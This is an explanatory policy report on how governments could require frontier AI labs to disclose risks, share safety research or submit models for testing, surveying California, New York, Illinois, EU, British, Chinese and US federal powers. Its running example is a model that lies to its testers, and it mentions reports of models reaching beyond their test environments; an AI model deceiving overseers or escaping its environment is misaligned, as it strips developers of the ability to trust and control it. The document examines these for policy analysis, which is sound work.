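# Government requirements for frontier AI labs to share safety research and submit models for secure testing

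## What would labs be required to share or submit?

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The learning produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. For practical purposes these numbers are the model, so anyone who has a copy can run it.

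The same companies do safety research, which covers making models behave as intended and measuring and reducing the harm they could do. It includes alignment research, the work on giving models the aims their developers intend, and more routine tasks such as checking whether a model would help someone break into a power company's network. Apart from what a few recent laws require, each lab decides how much of this work to share with outsiders.

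Governments could order a lab to share its safety research with competitors or the state, or to submit a risky model for testing at a secure site. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier labs to agree on common safety standards with government help, and Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed a federal framework, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a requirement to share safety work is vague, and very different laws could fit that description.

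### Three duties, one example

A disclosure duty legally requires a lab to give information to a government or the public. A sharing duty requires it to give research results to other developers, directly or through a public body. A testing duty requires it to let a government or an approved body test a model.

An example shows how much these differ. Suppose a lab finds that its newest model sometimes lies to the people testing it. The lab's researchers record the model's internal activity while it answers thousands of questions, some honestly and some not. They then train a small program to distinguish honest answers from lies using only that activity. This detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 2% of the honest answers.

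A disclosure duty would require the lab to report that its model lies, how often it lies, and the error rates of the lab's lie detector. Officials would learn from the report that the lab has a problem and a partial remedy, but a rival lab could not use it to rebuild the detector.

A sharing duty would require a lab to give other developers its method for building the detector: which internal activity to record, which questions to ask, and the code that trains it. Those developers could then train detectors for their own models, since a detector fitted to one model's internal activity will not usually work on another's. The public might still never learn that the first lab's model lied.

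Under a testing duty, the lab lets government testers work with the model, either on the lab's premises or at a secure testing facility with controlled access, vetted staff and isolated computers. The testers try to make the model lie in ways the lab did not think of and see whether the detector still catches it. Rival labs receive nothing, but the government learns whether the lab's numbers are accurate, which it could not tell from the lab's own report.

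Some proposals fall between these categories. Amodei wants labs to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. ABC News reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. An embedded evaluator could both test models and read unpublished research, so whether the arrangement also counts as sharing research depends on what the evaluator may pass on, and to whom. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed that Congress require AI companies to share data about their systems with independent researchers. This resembles a sharing duty, except that the recipients are not competitors.

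### What could change hands

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists things labs might exchange or do together, including joint testing, reports of near-misses, alignment methods, shared computing power, and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. A duty to hand over results would not cover joint undertakings such as a pause or a shared data centre. The things a lab could hand over are more limited, and each has its own drawback.

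| Item | In the deception case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A written account of how to build the detector | Each recipient must rebuild it for its own model |
| Test set | The questions that tempted the model to lie | If developers train on the questions, good scores stop meaning anything |
| Negative results | The detectors that failed, and why | Somebody has to write the failures up, with no product at the end of it |
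| Incident report | An account of a lie that misled a customer | It invites lawsuits and bad press |
| Code | The software that records internal activity and trains the detector | It may reveal how the lab builds and runs its models |
| Model access | Anything from permission to ask questions to a copy of the weights | Deeper access makes for better tests and a more damaging leak |

Model access needs the most careful wording in any law. A tester who can only type questions sees what a customer sees. The detector in the example needs more access because it works on activity inside the model. Testers can get this access on the lab's own machines without taking the weights away.

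The amount of information a lab shares matters, as well as the type. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and helped produce its May 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI at four large companies. According to *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), METR sent the companies a questionnaire. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk under study, so METR could not make broad requests like "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material. METR could ask about dangers it already suspected but had little chance of finding others.

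At the opposite extreme, the *ai 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs visible to the public immediately. In Cotra's summary, anyone could see what a lab's researchers see and run the experiments they can run, but customer data and model weights would stay secured, and even the researchers could not access the weights. Cotra likes the idea but acknowledges that the companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

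### From a pledge to an order

The duties above are legal, but labs can do all the same things voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement among its members, though Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

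A public pledge puts some pressure on labs, mostly through their reputations. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports). President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, with a vague reference to future laws or regulations. The companies later agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January. *White House says AI labs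 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these dated commitments involves sharing research results with another lab or submitting a model to a government tester.

A contract condition has more force. A defence ministry that buys access to a model could insist that its own testers examine every new version first. A lab that refused would lose the sale, though one with little government business might accept that. A licence condition is harder to escape. If the law forbids a company to train or release certain models without a licence, and the licence requires testing, a company that refuses testing must leave that line of business.

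The strictest kind of requirement is an order backed by penalties. It applies even to labs that want nothing from the government, and a lab that disobeys faces fines or a court order. The European Union's AI Act already requires evaluation and reporting from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

A government could apply any of these degrees of compulsion to any of the duties. For example, it could rely on a pledge for sharing and a criminal statute for testing, or the reverse. A vague duty with a harsh penalty may achieve less than a modest contract clause that specifies the test set and delivery date.

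### Why labs may share too little

The case for compulsion rests on an argument about incentives, and a made-up example with round numbers is the quickest way into it.

**Illustration (invented figures).** A safety method costs 10 to develop and is worth 6 to each of five labs.

- One lab that develops it alone spends 10 and gets 6, so it loses 4.
- If all five labs use it, they get 30 between them for the same 10, so together they gain 20.

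Left to themselves, none of the five pays for the method, although all would be better off if it existed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Felstead quotes, called the race to the bottom on safety a "collective action problem", in which everyone gains from cooperation but each party believes that defecting serves it better.

A sharing duty alone does not make it worthwhile for a lab to develop the method, because that lab still spends 10 and gets 6, while the other four each get 6 for free. If the five split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 4 ahead, but that requires a funding arrangement as well as an order to publish. The duty is more useful for methods that already exist. A lab may have paid the 10 anyway, perhaps because its customers demanded it, and sharing the method then brings the other four labs a total of 24 at almost no further cost.

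Gan, an economist, put the incentive problem into a formal model in November 2026. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs choose how fast to develop, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three have at stake. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan then asks how much safety an extra month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. Labs bound by a common rule accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.25 percent. Labs that race hold out for 8.3 percent. That figure has three parts:

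- 0.25 for ordinary impatience;
- 0.50 for the danger each lab leaves out of its reckoning;
- 7.5 for the contest for commercial leadership.

The model is about speed rather than sharing, and the 7.5 is closer to an assumption than a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at a chosen pace. Still, the proportions suggest that the five-lab example leaves out real labs' efforts to beat one another. It includes only their unwillingness to spend their own resources for one another's benefit.

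Some behavioural evidence suggests that rivalry itself changes safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind tended more towards the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. This is modest support, because volunteers in a simple game are in a very different position from a company's board.

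Labs have a selfish reason to share some safety work. An accident at one company could lead to public anger and new laws that affect all of them, so each has an interest in its rivals' models behaving well. This may help explain the voluntary cooperation that already exists. But that interest gives a lab much less reason to share a result that also helps it win customers.

### Help for rivals, and capability spillover

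In the five-lab example, the discoverer loses nothing by sharing its method. Suppose instead that 2 of the 6 that each rival gains comes out of the discoverer's sales, because customers who chose it for its reliability now have four other reliable suppliers. The discoverer then loses 8 by sharing. The five labs together still gain 16, but the discoverer has a strong reason to keep the method secret. A government order could force it to share, but the lab would then expect to gain less from the next such method it finds.

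The other difficulty is capability spillover, which occurs when a shared safety result also helps its recipients build more capable models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The technique makes models both better behaved and more useful as products. The deception detector could also make models more capable. If internal activity shows that a model worked out the right answer but gave a wrong one, a developer can train it to give the right one more often.

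Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two worries about sharing research. A shared result can improve the most advanced AI in the world, or it can help a laggard catch up with the leader. They write about rival states, chiefly the United States and China, but the distinction also applies to companies. A leading lab will worry most about laggards catching up, while someone who fears powerful AI in anyone's hands will worry more about the overall advance.

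Spillover also depends heavily on what is shared. Bucknall and colleagues judge two kinds of work easier to share: methods for verifying claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and written protocols, including common standards for reporting incidents. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, partly because tests for biological or nuclear dangers can themselves expose secrets. Their Cold War precedent is encouraging within limits. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which it could do because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

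Safety research is rarely easy to separate from a lab's commercial work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warned in 2019 that ideas, datasets and code can be hard to disentangle from a company's product plans. If labs had to share safety research, somebody would have to decide which parts of a result count. The lab knows the work best, but it also has the most to lose if the term is read broadly.

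Enough spillover might even slow the race. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding cannot get ahead of one another, so they stop racing and develop at the pace they would have chosen jointly. The dangerous stretch of development then takes 69 months instead of 18. Gan notes that in reality labs publish late and hold some research back, and that foreign rivals read the papers too. Even without these problems, a duty to share only safety results would not have this effect, because each lab would keep the findings that give it a lead.

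## What must frontier labs already disclose?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act, both in force as of December 2026, require frontier labs to disclose how they manage their models' most serious risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks and to submit the results to the science ministry. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no equivalent law and relies on a voluntary agreement with six companies, while Britain relies mostly on labs' voluntary cooperation.

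### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, such a company must provide:

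- a published framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its unreleased model weights;
- a published report with each new model, which summarises its assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
- a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models inside the company, which goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
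- a report to the same office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

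Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest developer classed as "large". Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so one that failed to report an incident would face no fine under it. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little there.

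The lab in the earlier example, whose model lies to its testers, would have to disclose very little to California. Deception is a critical safety incident only if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lies told in deception tests would therefore not count. The lying might still appear in the report published with the model if the lab had assessed it as a sign that the model could evade control. But the report needs only summaries, so the lab could leave out the error rates of its lie detector, and certainly the method for building it. The lab may also redact trade secrets if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years.

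A larger gap in the definition is that theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a lab's best model, the lab would have nothing to report under SB 53 until somebody got hurt. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed cases in 2026 in which their models had reached beyond their test environments. Such a case falls outside the definition if nobody is injured, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way described above or the damage reached a catastrophic scale.

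The law's defenders would answer that it is meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own precautions and disclosing their reasoning, and public bodies checking their claims. It also says California still has to ensure, among other things, that serious incidents are sufficiently reported.

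The threshold may also need to change, because a lab that reaches the same capability with less computing does not have to produce any of these documents for that model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The state can also get information from a lab's employees. A frontier lab may not stop employees who manage these risks from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or punish them for doing so.

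### The state laws that come next

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

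| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for some duties, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
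| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

Some of New York's requirements differ from California's by small changes of wording that have real effects. California requires a framework that describes how the lab "approaches" each risk, while New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires one that describes "in detail" how the lab "handles" it. A lab in California can submit its three-monthly summaries on a different reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree.

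New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The regulator's power to make rules could matter more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the financial services department may adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the act, whereas California's agency lacks such broad authority. New York could therefore ask for more detailed reports without passing another statute. Using rules to make developers share safety research would be harder, because the act contains no such duty to carry out.

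According to the same analysis, New York's and California's laws could be prime targets for the federal government. President Trump has directed agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

Illinois is the first state to require frontier labs to hire outside auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law takes effect in stages, with audits starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a lab has followed the law's framework requirements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the lab must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but can impose its own security and confidentiality rules.

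California is less strict about outside assessment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on it in September 2026, and neither requires a lab to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a class of state-designated assessors called independent verification organisations. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis called them "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to engage one. Labs have an incentive to do so because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. The assessors must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and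 funding.

AB 1405 regulates auditors who check AI companies' compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, they must join a public register before offering or conducting these audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The lab receives the audit report. Auditors may not seek a job with a company they are auditing, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would compromise their independence. Those who break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general.

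### The European Union can ask for more

The AI Act gives officials powers that no American state has. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine the companies that provide them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act, chiefly the rules on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

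The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so the authorities can learn about a model before it is finished. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation methods and results. It must give that documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, on request.

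Article 91 lets the Commission demand any information beyond the standard file that it needs to check whether a developer is complying. It can also request information on behalf of the act's panel of independent scientists. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Before sending one, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, a less formal exchange that could make the demand unnecessary.

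Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the lab's documentation is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this. It can require the lab to give access through an API, which lets other software use the model, or by further technical means, and it can ask for source code.

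For the lab with the lying model, the difference from California is large. Under Article 91, the Commission could ask for the lie detector's error rates, and probably for a full account of the method if it needed one to judge whether the lab had dealt with the risk. Under Article 92, its experts could then try to make the model lie. A developer that refuses access, withholds information or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $900 million, 900 times California's maximum for a single violation.

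The act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets the act's requirements, and a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

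Under the safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office its risk framework and then a report on each model, generally by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases, independent evaluators must also have tested the model. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death. Theft of model weights must be reported within five days even if nobody is harmed, whereas California would not require a report in that case.

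### Britain and China

Britain has no statute aimed at frontier models. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's AI testing and research body, examines models by agreement with the labs and cannot compel a lab to hand one over. Other regulators can demand information for their own purposes. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can require a company to explain how it uses personal data, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can question providers of chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another. It can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, under the Online Safety Act. Neither power covers a model that deceives its testers unless the deception involves personal data or harmful content.

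China can demand extensive disclosure, but mostly about the content that models produce for the public. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of any service offered to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. National guidance for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. During an inspection, officials can make the provider explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling that data, and how the algorithm works. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws allow fines.

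The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover a model used only inside a Chinese lab. California, by contrast, requires regular summaries of such internal use.

### The White House accord

At federal level the main text is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Its full title speaks of "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". In Mascellino's account, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

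1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

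The companies later agreed to deadlines of 31 December for hiring auditors and 31 January for minimum standards, so the auditors could be hired a month before the standards they will presumably audit against are ready. The subject of the audits is also partly undecided. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, citing the news site Semafor, reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor.

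The accord adds little disclosure even if every company keeps its word, because the reports it describes go no further than each company's own directors. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, because the accord creates no regulatory requirement. This is deliberate, as the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them at the unveiling, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The federal government's own reviews of new models, under an executive order of 2 June, are voluntary too. The framework for them was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

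### Does any of this reach a rival lab?

None of these texts requires a lab to share safety research with a competitor, but several come close enough to show what a sharing requirement would have to add.

| Text | Nearest approach to sharing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and the Illinois act | Rivals can read the published frameworks | The documents describe precautions, without the methods or code needed to copy them |
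| SB 813 | Engineers from competing AI companies sit in state working groups on standards | Nobody has to bring research results |
| AB 1405 | The audited lab gets a report | No other lab does |
| EU AI Act | Companies that build on a model receive documentation of its abilities and limits | The documentation helps them use the model, and contains no safety research |
| Code of Practice | The preamble recognises the benefit of sharing evaluation methods | The preamble creates no commitment |
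| British and Chinese powers | Officials can demand technical information | The information goes to the regulator |
| White House accord | Signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and best practices | Attendance is voluntary, and so is anything they disclose there |

Most of the laws also make it hard for an agency to pass on what it learns. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests. Officials in both states can forward incident reports to other parts of government, but have no comparable authority to send them to another developer. Each state will publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A rival reading the summary could learn that some model had deceived its developer, but probably not how the developer detected the deception.

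The European Union has the strongest power to obtain safety research, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. If the AI Office used Article 91 to get the lab's full method for the lie detector, it could use the method to judge that lab's model, but it could not simply give the method to other labs whose models might also be lying.

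## Which existing American powers could compel a lab?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence, and a president could probably use it to order frontier labs to disclose more about their models. Testing is harder to compel, and no existing statute clearly lets the government make a lab share its safety research with a competitor. Other federal powers apply only when a lab takes specific actions, such as sending technology abroad, applying for a patent or selling to the Pentagon.

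### A law on short renewals

Most of the DPA expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again. Its powers lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them in November, but only until 30 January 2026, and then extended them to 30 September. The latest extension is one clause in a stopgap funding law. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

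When the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new contracts with DPA priority, though they could arguably still place orders under old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that never expire, including section 708, on voluntary agreements, but not section 705, on gathering information. However, section 705's own wording gives the president its powers for two years after the act ends. After a lapse, officials could therefore argue that labs must still answer their questions, but the labs could dispute this.

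A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow it, allowing the president to issue priority orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. For an order aimed at AI, the president would presumably have to declare a national emergency first, a modest obstacle since presidents declare them often. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but that the Senate had no matching bill by August.

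The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government therefore can't use the act to seize a lab's model weights.

### Priority orders and allocations

Title I of the DPA lets the president give government orders priority. An agency marks its contract as "rated", and the supplier must accept it and fill it before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. The president need only consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a model able to attack power grids would probably qualify.

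Title I sets a stricter test for orders that control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a general condition on Title I, but the statute applies it only to these orders. An order for one lab's model would not need the finding, but a plan to ration the model among all its customers would.

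Title I is in active use. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication a week before the underlying authority expires, sets up procedures for rated orders and allocations in energy.

Title I is better suited to compelling testing than disclosure. If a lab sells access to the model from the earlier example, which lies to its testers, an agency could place a rated order for the same access and have its own staff run the tests. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An unreleased model fits that description, as does a lie detector that the lab built for its own researchers. Commerce could rewrite the rules, because the statute requires only that the company be capable of filling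 the order. Until it does, Title I is weakest for unreleased models, where early testing would be most useful.

A president could try to use Title I to make a lab share research by relying on the act's definition of "materials", which covers technical information that goes with the use of a product. The president could argue that the detector's method is technical information about AI models, and so can be allocated to other labs. But the definition more naturally covers things like a manual that comes with a machine, and a court might well decide that the method is a separate piece of research. No president has tried this argument on an AI lab.

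A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, and the individuals responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Under the act, a company that obeys owes no damages if complying makes it break another contract, such as a promise to serve a customer first.

### Section 705 and the 2023 reporting rule

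Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the strongest basis for a disclosure duty. It lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means, require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the act. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A lab might argue that California already has adequate data in the risk summaries the lab files there, although those contain much less than federal officials could request.

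President Biden used this power on frontier labs. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general models that could seriously threaten security. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the figure California later adopted, and models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23. Companies had to report:

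- their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human control through deception, so the lab in the example would have had to report its test results on lying and describe its remedy. It would not have had to supply the detector's code, and the reports went only to the government.

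The duty began in late January 2024, when the White House announced that it had used the DPA to compel developers to report safety test results. Commerce ran a pilot survey that year and in September proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any qualifying training run planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce thought no more than 15 companies met the thresholds. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

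Critics objected that Congress wrote the DPA to support defence production, while the order used it to supervise a product the government feared. Section 705 allows only information requests that serve the act, and the critics doubted that a company's tests for dangerous behaviour had much to do with military supply. Republicans on a House oversight subcommittee titled a March 2024 hearing "White House Overreach on AI". The critics could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance.

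Commerce answered that it had long required companies to complete surveys about the defence industry, and that the armed forces need to know whether the models they might depend on are safe and reliable. These surveys usually cover production. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to wider use of industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. Questions about a model's tendency to deceive are less typical, but a military buyer has an obvious interest in the answers. A questionnaire for 15 companies is also much narrower than the power-plant rules in *West Virginia*. The government would probably have won a challenge to the reporting duty, but would have had a much harder case if it had used section 705 to license models. No court decided the question before the order was revoked.

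The revocation left the underlying power intact, so a later president could require the reports again without Congress as long as section 705 remains in force. The power to inspect "property" might even support some testing. Watching a lab rerun its own tests is arguably inspecting property, but spending weeks trying new ways to make the model lie is research, and a lab would challenge that in court.

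Section 705 might also let the government share one lab's disclosures with others. The government must keep a company's confidential answers secret unless the president determines that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". In principle, the president could collect the lab's full detection method and release it to four rivals. But the clause looks more like an emergency exception than a way to run a research exchange, and the lab would demand compensation for the lost trade secret.

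### Agreements that labs may decline

Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements to cooperate under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The president must first find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.

President Trump made a finding in those words in a memorandum to the defence secretary on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. It concerned munitions and supply chains. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, as saying that such agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially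 collude" on shared problems.

A similar agreement could let frontier labs exchange lie detectors, failed methods and test questions. The provision for these agreements is the only part of the Defense Production Act designed for competitors to work together, and it does not expire. Participation is voluntary, so the lab with the most valuable research could stay out.

### Emergency powers and export controls

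The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president can also demand records and reports about these transactions.

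The conditions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are easier to meet for foreign customers than for domestic labs. Executive Order 14110 relied on the act when it told Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreigners who rented computing power to train large models, and Commerce proposed that rule in January 2024. A president could stretch the act to cover a lab by pointing to its foreign shareholders, but the danger from an American company's own model does not come from abroad in any ordinary sense. The Supreme Court also limited the act's broad wording in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs.

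Export controls are easier for the government to defend in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. Commerce can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025 it listed the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

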